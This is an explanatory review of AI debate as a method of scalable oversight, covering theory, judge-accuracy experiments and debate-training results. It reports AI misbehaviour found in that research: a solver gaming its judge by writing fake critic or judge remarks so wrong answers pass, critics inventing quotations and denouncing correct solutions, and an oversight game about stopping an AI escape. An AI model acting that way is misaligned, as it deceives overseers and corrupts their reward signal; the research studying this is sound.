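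Suppose the proposer supports a false answer with 10 claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The opponent gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. The claim the proposer picks is probably true, in which case the opponent's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the proposer does the same in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. The proposer therefore gains very little from arguments whose flaw neither side can find.

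An opponent can use the same tactic against a true answer. Suppose the answer depends on 60 claims, all of them true, and the opponent gives each a 98 per cent chance. If it multiplies these chances as though the claims were independent, it gets 0.98⁶⁰, or about a 30 per cent chance that all of them are true. Each estimate is off by only two percentage points, so the honest proposer has no large error to point to.

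The method therefore works only for arguments that are "stable". Suppose each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε,

however the errors fall. The authors' example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when in fact two thirds of them do. To overturn it, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is about 4. For a proof with 60 steps that must all be right, ρ is 60, because a 1-in-60 chance of error at each step can be enough to guarantee one error somewhere.

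Prover-estimator debate rejects a true answer when all the arguments for it are unstable, because the method can't tell unstable arguments from false ones. The prover also has to know whether each of its smaller claims is true. These requirements exclude some answers that both debaters know to be correct. One proposal is for debaters to write mathematical claims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and to use prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

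The bound on the opponent's computation grows in proportion to q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of supporting claims at each level. This factor is 1,536 when q is 3 and about 11 billion when q is 10. The full bound also includes factors for the length of the question, the depth of the debate and the accuracy required, which multiply these figures.

A stable argument needs fewer debates for training. With 10 claims at each of five levels, an opponent that guessed would find a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. If ρ is 4, training needs of the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to get a useful signal. But an argument usually becomes stable by drawing on many separate pieces of evidence, and a larger q greatly increases the computation the opponent needs. A trained opponent might need far less computation than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

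An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors corrected it in the July 2026 version. Under the corrected theorem, honest answers earn more on average, but not every debate is guaranteed to reach a correct verdict. The proof shows that a good enough opponent of limited size exists, but its method for constructing one needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

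### Whether debaters can learn to win

Proofs about debate usually assume that the debaters already know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they have to learn this from her verdicts. Questions arrive one at a time. The proposer answers yes or no, the two debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer. Each wrong answer from the proposer counts as a mistake.

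Debaters may never find a winning strategy even when one exists. In one example, the same question comes up every round and the proposer has two possible arguments. One convinces the judge of the correct answer whatever the opponent says. If the proposer uses the other, weaker argument, the opponent's reply decides the verdict. Suppose the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument, and the opponent's reply supports that answer. The proposer wins, so it has no reason to change and repeats the mistake in every round. If the initial choices are random, this happens a quarter of the time, so the proposer is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average.

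This seemingly useless opponent is optimal if the aim is to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case, because every opponent always loses to a perfect proposer. Lechner and colleagues suggest ignoring the debates that the opponent could not have won. The best opponent then contradicts the proposer whenever it can do so successfully, and the average number of mistakes in the example falls to at most 1.5.

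Even this better objective doesn't guarantee learning. In another example, the judge reveals the correct answer to one special question whatever the debaters say. The answer to every other question is "no", but the proposer can't know which of two arguments will convince the judge, so it loses half of those debates against a strong opponent. This means a proposer that loses half of all debates is as good as possible in the worst case, even if it keeps guessing at the special question after the judge has revealed the answer. If that question comes up every time, the proposer is wrong half the time, whereas two debaters that cooperate to avoid mistakes would be wrong at most once.

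Lechner and colleagues present this as a case where learning is impossible for opposed debaters but easy for cooperating ones. Their proof shows only that the objective permits a failure to learn, because a proposer that remembered the answer to the special question would also be optimal in the worst case and would make at most one mistake. Cooperation is also a strong assumption, because a developer who can't see the correct answers can't directly reward two models for giving them.

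Lechner and colleagues define a "debate learning dimension", d, for cooperating debaters. It measures how hard it is to work out the right answers from the judge's verdicts alone. Formally, d is the lowest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee, whatever questions arrive, when those verdicts are always reliable.

Suppose there is one yes-or-no question and 40 possible arguments. If the answer is yes, exactly one of the arguments convinces the judge of it. If the answer is no, none does. The debaters can try two arguments in each debate, so they need up to 20 debates to try them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no until they know the answer, they make at most 10 mistakes.

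Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first k times she hears it. The debaters can't rule out an argument until they have tried it k + 1 times, so they may have to go through the whole list repeatedly. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there are problems where k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to dk. They also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average, so the number of mistakes need not grow faster than dk.

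In ordinary online learning, the learner sees an answer after each question, but k of these answers are wrong. The best methods make about k mistakes, plus terms that matter less as k grows. In the hardest debate problems, the number of mistakes is proportional to d times the number of wrong verdicts, which is 20,000 when d = 20 and 1,000 verdicts are wrong. More debates don't necessarily help, because the proposer's error rate may never fall to the judge's.

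The judge's errors do more harm in debate than in ordinary learning because bad arguments have already made the verdicts less reliable. In one example, the answer to every question is the same, and a reliable judge finds it for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Debaters that choose their arguments at random see the right verdict three quarters of the time, so they can follow the majority and make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the debates, the right one appears with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then contain no information, and the proposer is wrong half the time. An ordinary learner with the same judge would still see the correct answer two thirds of the time and could work it out.

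Lechner and colleagues built these problems to be hard. Real debaters start with an advantage because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023, language models have already learned a great deal about human judgement before debate training begins. That should leave fewer possibilities to rule out, and so a smaller d. Nobody has measured d for a language model and a human judge, so the theory gives a reason to care about rare judging errors but no estimate of their effect in practice.

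### Competing with other ways to train a model

Hubinger thinks the training method itself could be competitive. In debate, a model learns by playing a zero-sum game against a copy of itself, an approach that worked well in Go and in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. But a computer can score those games, and a debate needs a human judge. This leaves developers with much less data, so the model must learn more from each example.

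One remedy is to train another model to predict the judge's verdicts and use its predictions as the reward. Irving and colleagues expected this to take fairly few resources, because the predictor needn't be as capable as the debaters if judging is easier than debating. Hubinger accepts that it could solve the data shortage but warns that it could create many new safety and competitiveness problems.

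He is more positive about what a finished debater could do, because of a technique called cross-examination. A debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the later arguments, which makes it harder for the opponent to change its story. With cross-examination, debaters of unlimited strength could lead a polynomial-time judge to the right answer on every problem in NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check. Theorists have shown that approval-based amplification can reach NP, a much smaller class.

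Hubinger calls this a strong theoretical argument for debate, but adds that the practical difference may be very small because no real model is arbitrarily strong. The obfuscated-arguments problem strengthens this reservation, since it arises when the debaters can't search the whole argument.

He also points out some positions may be easier to defend than others, whether or not they are true. For example, an argument with many parts gives the opponent more to attack. If that happened at the billing company, the model might learn to recommend a small patch because it was easier to defend, even when rewriting the database code would work better.

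## How much a debate improves the judge's verdict

A judge who hears both sides will still sometimes pick the wrong winner if some false answers are easier to defend than true ones. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly by running debates between already trained models and comparing the verdicts with known answers. These experiments don't train the debaters, but they matter for capability because the verdict would be the reward in training.

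Suppose an answer earns 1 when the judge approves it and 0 when she rejects it. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

P(approved | right) − P(approved | wrong).

The smaller this difference is, the less the policy learns from each of the judge's verdicts. If the difference is zero, the policy learns nothing from them about which answers are right.

### Hidden texts and visible problems

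In the early experiments, the debaters had read a story and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve the verdicts. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate improved verdicts when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in the 2023 consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

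Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from language models. Judges were 75.6 per cent accurate with debate, compared with 92.5 per cent when they could read the text. Verdicts became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were more persuasive, because persuasive skill helped consultants more when they were wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that judges agree more often with stronger consultants, whether or not the consultants are right.

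A judge who lacks the text can gain a lot from one well-chosen quotation. This is weak evidence that debate would help the billing engineer, who can read all the code but may not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but on most other tasks it helped a little or not at all.

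In another test, the models chose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only a consultant was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so training on those verdicts could reinforce the model's existing mistakes. When an opponent argued back, the judge did slightly worse if the model had chosen correctly, but much better if it had chosen wrongly.

### When a critic helps

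In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the artificial handicap from consultancy. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its own solution. In debate, another copy of the same model, the critic, then said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

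They scored the judges by macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of approved answers that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge approves. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". It penalises a judge who approves everything. If 60.8 per cent of the answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 37.8 out of 100.

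Debate produced a macro-F1 7 to 16 points higher than consultancy did for three of the five pairs of models, and made no clear difference for the other two. The smallest of the three gains, 7.3 points, came from a pair of Qwen models with a simpler prompt. The same pair gained 14 points with the main prompt.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update by the same researchers, added three pairings in mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. In the "Answer alone" setup, the one closest to ordinary RLAIF, the judge saw only the problem and the solution.

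| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
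| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as an improvement over consultancy in five of the eight pairings. But in mathematics, every judge did worse after seeing the proposer defend its answer than after seeing the answer alone, so part of debate's advantage there comes from undoing that harm. For gpt-oss in mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but did no better than showing the answer alone.

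A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges who approve and reject about equally often. If half the answers are right, a judge who approves a random half of them scores 50, while one who approves a random 90 per cent scores about 40. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the stronger Qwen pair on code and found that random judges with the same approval rates would have differed by only about one point, while the real gap was 14. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on code and by nearly 11 for both logic pairings.

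For that Qwen pair, the published scores and approval rates imply that the judge approved about 95 per cent of right answers with or without a critic, and that adding the critic cut its approval of wrong answers from about 62 per cent to 33. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers therefore rose from 0.34 to 0.62. If the remaining errors were random, a learner could tell right answers from wrong ones with roughly a quarter as many verdicts.

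### What the critic has to know

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. With gpt-oss and the weaker Qwen pair on code, the critic had almost no such advantage.

Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those whose critiques didn't help. The premise that evaluation is easier than generation, on which MONA also relies, therefore held in all five original pairings, but it did not predict where debate would work.

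The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge verified the solution in 67–82 per cent of its correct verdicts under the two forms of consultancy. With a critic present, it did so in only 16–31 per cent and tended to summarise the critic's view instead. The judges that benefited from debate verified at least 91 per cent of the time when a critic was present.

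These percentages cover only correct verdicts, and the judges look worse in the update. There, the stronger Qwen judge's recall was 88 per cent when the critic was right and 47 per cent when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because the critic is probably wrong more often on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often just accepts the critic's opinion without checking it.

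Argument beyond the first critique added no measurable benefit. For the pairs that benefited in the original experiment, full debate and a single critique led to the same verdict in 94–99 per cent of cases. Stopping after one critique saves computation, but the result also means that these experiments don't support the theoretical claim that each further reply extends the range of questions the judge can decide correctly. The critic could agree with the proposer, and the commenter thought the method sounded more like a grader with extra help than an adversarial debate.

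### When the judge is out of her depth

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested much weaker judges on expert-level questions. They kept only questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. After a debate in which neither model could change its answer, the judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time, no better than choosing between the two answers at random. They were right 57.0 per cent of the time when they instead read arguments that the two models had written without seeing each other's.

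The best result, 62.1 per cent, came from telling the models to look for the source of their disagreement and letting them change their answers. But the models nearly always agreed in the end, and the judge then accepted their answer at least 99 per cent of the time. A reward based on this method would mostly measure what the two models could agree on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, but training on that reward would give a policy an incentive to be dishonest. Always accepting the better model's answer in each pair would have done slightly better, at 64.6 per cent. With stronger judges, debate did better than the cooperative method.

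People may be better judges than small models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated which of two more specific statements was true.

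Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy group, accuracy was roughly unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but that group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine points above it.

A developer could get better verdicts by combining those of several judges or by discarding those given with low confidence. When Carro and colleagues weighted several people's votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. In a pooled sample of individual verdicts, those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for the whole sample. But only 27.6 per cent of verdicts met that threshold, so a developer would have to pay for more than three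 verdicts for each one it could use as a reward.

The model judges varied more than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers gave them no false beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though this could be chance. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did. When the researchers instructed the models to hold true or false beliefs, so that accuracy started near 50 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points and GPT-4o seven, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not clearly change.

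### Choosing answers by debate

A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate policy, because training changes which answers the judge sees. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated this effect in 2026 without training a model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored the results, and the researchers calculated how often the highest-scoring of n sampled solutions was correct.

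If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst to best by score, and n are drawn with replacement, the chance of choosing the one at rank r is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite therefore has a 2 per cent chance of being selected when n is 1, 18 per cent when n is 10 and 33 per cent when n is 20. Raising n simulates stronger training because it moves the policy towards whatever the judge prefers. With rebuttals, the method takes about 52,500 model calls and costs roughly $500 per problem.

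On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made the proposer win more often but give fewer correct answers. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. The critic also reduced the judge's mistakes on formal proofs in Lean. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points.

A round of rebuttals raised accuracy further on code and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' result, perhaps because Arcadia's debaters could not reason in private before they spoke. Arcadia's critics often listed several false flaws before they found the real one, which made the judge suspicious, and a rebuttal might help separate the false flaws from the real one. The judge also had to give a verdict without reasoning first.

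Selecting the critic's best arguments made no clear difference to the proposer's accuracy compared with using an ordinary prompted critic. If this also holds in training, developers could avoid training an opponent, but the main experiments used only 28 problems and could not have detected a small benefit. Selecting among 50 answers also can't reveal a trick that works on every problem, because it treats each problem separately, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning could learn the trick on one problem and reuse it on the others.

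### As the debaters pull ahead

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how a weaker model's chances of overseeing a stronger one change as the gap in general ability between them grows. They measured ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. With a gap of 400 points, people should prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11.

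They used four games, in which the weaker model had to judge a debate, catch a liar in the party game Mafia, find a flaw deliberately hidden in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. They then estimated how often a chain would succeed if each trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which then became the next checker. The chain fails if any check fails, so the risk grows with each link, as it does with each level of a deep tree of subquestions.

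With the best number of links, the estimated success rates at a 400-point gap were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for hidden flaws in code and 9.4 for the escape game. The rates generally fell as the gap grew. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the estimate for debate at this gap is less than two percentage points better than guessing. A random player almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher rate doesn't mean it is much safer.

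The estimate is also an extrapolation, since the models in the experiment were at most 274 points apart. The measurements were more encouraging. On most question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating a given judge. This makes sense if more capable models are better at both arguing for falsehoods and exposing them. The results suggest that the judge's ability matters more than the size of the gap between judge and debaters, at least for debaters not trained to win.

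### What this predicts for training

The best results suggest that debate could noticeably improve a model. In the stronger Qwen pair's coding experiment, 73.7 per cent of the proposer's answers were right. The figures imply that 81 per cent of the answers the judge approved were right after consultancy, and 89 per cent after debate. A developer who trained the model only on approved answers would therefore get much cleaner data from debate than from consultancy, though a program that ran the tests could provide cleaner data still.

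The critic's accuracy probably limits how much debate can improve the judge's verdict. In the original pairings where debate worked, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. If this holds during training, the reward will reflect merit that the critic can detect, even when the judge alone could not. The critic should improve along with the policy if both are copies of the same model, which would raise the limit. But copies also tend to miss the same mistakes, and the debate won't reveal those to the judge.

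The predicted result is much worse when the judge is weak and the questions are hard. Verdicts like those in Jiang and colleagues' debates would give right and wrong answers almost the same average reward, and more training would not fix that. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers first check whether the critic is better than the judge on the tasks they care about. Developers can do this only where they have known answers.

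## What debate training achieves against training on correct answers

The quality of a judge's verdicts is only indirect evidence of how well a model would learn from them. Kenton and colleagues tested that learning in their 2026 mathematics experiments, which provide the most direct measurement of debate's capability cost.

Earlier studies of debate training measured the judge's accuracy, not the debater's. Anthropic (2023) trained a model to debate itself in front of a judge that was also learning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that this did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. In the 2024 paper's own experiment, a small Llama 3 model argued about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points and nearly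 doubled the number of words the model quoted from the story. Training it to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. But one debater in every pair had to defend a wrong answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model better at answering questions.

### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues started from a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each debate is about one mathematics problem.

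1. As the solver, the model reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. As the critic, the same model reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. A judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes on whether the final answer is right. It votes eight times, and r is the share of votes for the solver.
4. The solver earns a reward of r, and the critic earns 1 − r.

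The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze so it does not learn from its mistakes. The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The policy is slightly worse than the judge at these problems at first but soon becomes better. The researchers chose this setup because they expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next.

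For comparison, they also trained the same starting model with the judge but no critic (judge-only training) and on correct answers (RLVR).

After training, the solver answers without the critic, so running it takes no more compute than running a model trained in either of the other ways. Debate's only disadvantages are therefore extra training compute and lower accuracy.

### How far debate fell short

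The researchers held back half of the problems to test the models. The table gives each method's highest accuracy on these, as a percentage, along with the judge model's own score.

| Method | Peak accuracy | Points below training on correct answers | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77.3 | – | 1 |
| Debate | 74.7 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Judge only | 72.6 | 4.7 | 3 |
| Judge model solving the problems itself | 66.7 | 10.6 | – |

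Debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between judge-only training and training on correct answers. With the unrounded scores, the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The solver trained on correct answers got 22.7 per cent of the problems wrong, and the debate-trained solver got 25.3 per cent wrong. The remaining loss is about 2.6 points, or about 11 per cent more errors.

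The solver surpassed its judge even without a critic. Training on the judge's verdicts alone took it almost six points past the judge's own score, closing 56 per cent of the gap between the judge and a solver trained on correct answers. Debate closed 76 per cent of the gap, so adding the critic helped, but less than training on the weak judge's verdicts did.

These estimates are fairly uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent chance that debate's peak is higher than that of judge-only training, but they warn that the figure is too high because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The published intervals, which have the same fault, imply that debate's loss against correct answers could be anything from less than one point to more than four. Only one run used correct answers, so nobody knows how much that result would vary between runs.

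Comparing peak accuracy also makes judge-only training look better than it would be in practice. Its accuracy rose quickly, peaked and then fell, while the debate-trained solver stayed near its peak for the rest of the run. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so she is likely to end up with a model worse than the judge-only peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important in practice than the two extra points.

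### How the solver fooled a judge with no critic

During judge-only training, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. To follow the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is correct and about 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

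TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, FP is the number of wrong answers it approves, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects.

Suppose that 75 of a solver's 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 70 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.58. The solver then learns to sound more authoritative, and the judge approves 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96, but the MCC drops to 0.24. A right answer now gets only 0.11 more reward than a wrong one on average, compared with 0.53 before, so training favours correct mathematics much less strongly.

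The real solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 is finished by lunch. The solver had to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. It assumed that letter 9 arrives before any other letter leaves the pile, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the boss might deliver letter 9 later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch. Below its answer, the solver added remarks from an invented critic who found no flaws, and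 the judge approved the solution.

The solver did not learn to do this in debate, where a real critic could attack the answer. The solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. But the judge worked through the solutions step by step, and its MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared pairs of solutions instead of judging them one at a time, the solver learned to fool it even faster. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more sharply, perhaps because the format left it less capacity for the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they trained models to write checkable solutions.

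Rewards dropped less on new problems with judge-only training and debate than with training on correct answers, and the difference grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the training data. They interpret this apparent advantage as a warning, because a trick that fools the judge on one problem will often work on the next, whereas much of the skill needed to solve a problem is particular to it. A small gap between training and validation rewards can therefore mean that the solver has learned something general about the judge.

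### What debate training costs

Debate training was slower to reach its peak. Training two players at once was unstable, so Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model's weights. Only about half of each batch trained the solver, and the rest trained the critic.

If progress depended only on these two things, the solver would learn about an eighth as much from each step as before (1/4 × 1/2). That is probably an underestimate, because large steps are partly wasted and the critic's training may also improve the mathematical skill that both roles share. But the two roles could just as easily interfere with each other. Giving each its own weights would prevent this and double the memory needed.

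Developers could avoid much of the expense if an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one, but the evidence conflicts. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than judge-only training, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments, however, optimising the critic made no measurable improvement. The results may differ because the solver in those experiments could not learn a way past a fixed critic and reuse it on later problems.

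A fair comparison should also account for other uses of the extra computing power that debate requires. Arcadia Alignment tested one such use by letting the solver think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal proofs in Lean. Nobody has made this comparison for full training runs.

### The critic's word limit

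In the first debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's responses had no length limit and kept getting longer. The judge tended to favour long arguments, and the critic was soon winning on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers think debate training will usually end with the critic fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way.

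To solve this, they penalised any critique longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. All three limits on critiques kept training stable, and the solver reached similar accuracy with each.

A short critique can be enough to expose a wrong solution. In one debate, the solver looked for the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a certain boundary value was possible. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that a cubic equation needed three positive roots but had only one real root at this value. The judge checked the claim at length and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and saw that the objection was wrong.

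But the limit didn't make the critic honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded only for rejections. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also objected to ambiguous wording and announced catastrophic flaws in bold type and capital letters. With a 150-word limit, it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy held up.

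The limit may also remove criticism that the judge needs. A critic can explain in one hundred words that a database rewrite would drop half-finished payments, but may need more to explain a fault that depends on how five programs interact. A developer who limits critiques to that length is choosing not to train against such faults. The experiments couldn't show how much this matters, because critiques long enough to explain a subtle error were also long enough to fool the judge.

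### A weaker judge and a right of reply

In a further experiment, the researchers made the judge much weaker by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to 50 words. The judge could hardly have solved the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the arguments. The researchers compared judge-only training, debate with one critique, and debate in which the solver could reply to the critique.

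The solver became least accurate with no critic and most accurate when it could reply, nearly matching the accuracy it had reached under the normal judge with one critique. The reply had made no difference under the normal judge, because the verdicts were already reliable.

This is the best evidence so far that argument beyond the first critique can help in training. Arnesen and colleagues had found little sign that it helps. Their judge was right 77 per cent of the time in debates and 75 per cent of the time when it read arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals but left open whether rebuttals would help during training.

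The transcripts were less encouraging. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver used its reply to accuse the critic in capital letters. Even so, the judge's short verdicts dealt more with the mathematics than they had when the solver gave no reply. Kenton and colleagues call the result only tentatively positive.

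### A second experiment, with a less reliable judge

Another team ran a similar comparison at about the same time, with smaller models and a well-known set of competition problems. Two copies of Qwen3-30B debated, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged. As in the Gemini experiment, debate produced a more accurate solver than consultancy and a less accurate one than training on correct answers. But the team ran each method only once, and had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy.

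Meanwhile, the judge got worse. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh and emphatic language, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. With Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the same thing happened more slowly, and the differences between the training methods mostly disappeared.

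Extra turns also increased the cost. The team estimated that the critic accounted for more than half of the text the model trained on in the longer version. A run of 100 steps cost about $250, which is cheap for an experiment, but most of that money went on text a developer would never use after training.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the choice of problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems in that set, and they suspect this is why the other team limited how long it could think. When most solutions are correct, a critic has to discredit correct ones to win often. In the Gemini experiment, about a quarter of the solutions were wrong even at the solver's peak, so the critic could earn a fair amount of reward by finding real mistakes.

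The judges also differed in ability. The Llama judge was swayed by forceful language, whereas the Gemini judge usually checked the critic's claims. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps only if the judge verifies what the critic says. The word limit probably mattered too, since the Gemini critic behaved much like the Qwen critic when it could write at length.

The Qwen team blamed the debate rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and always speaks last. These rules can't be the whole explanation, because the critic in the main Gemini debates had the same incentive and also spoke last, yet the judge remained fairly reliable. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed.

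### Why the solver can improve under an unfair judge

A solver can become more accurate even while its judge rejects more correct answers, because training depends on how much more reward a right answer gets than a wrong one. A harsher judge can still reward right answers more than wrong ones.

Suppose the solver tries a problem eight times and gets it right four times. At first, the judge approves 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.65. The Qwen team subtracted each problem's average reward, which would give right answers 0.25 on average and wrong ones −0.25. Once the critic has learned to pressure the judge into rejecting most answers, the approval rates fall to 30 and 10 per cent, and the average reward falls to 0.20. Right answers now get 0.10 on average and wrong ones −0.10. Training still favours right answers, even though the judge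 rejects most of them.

The solver does learn more slowly with the second set of approval rates, because telling right answers from wrong ones with the same confidence would take nearly six times as many yes-or-no verdicts. Approving a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, it teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward.

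This protection fails if the critic wins every debate. Right and wrong answers then receive almost the same reward, and the small differences that remain mostly reflect luck or style. That probably explains why accuracy collapsed when the Gemini critic had no word limit but kept rising in the Qwen experiment.

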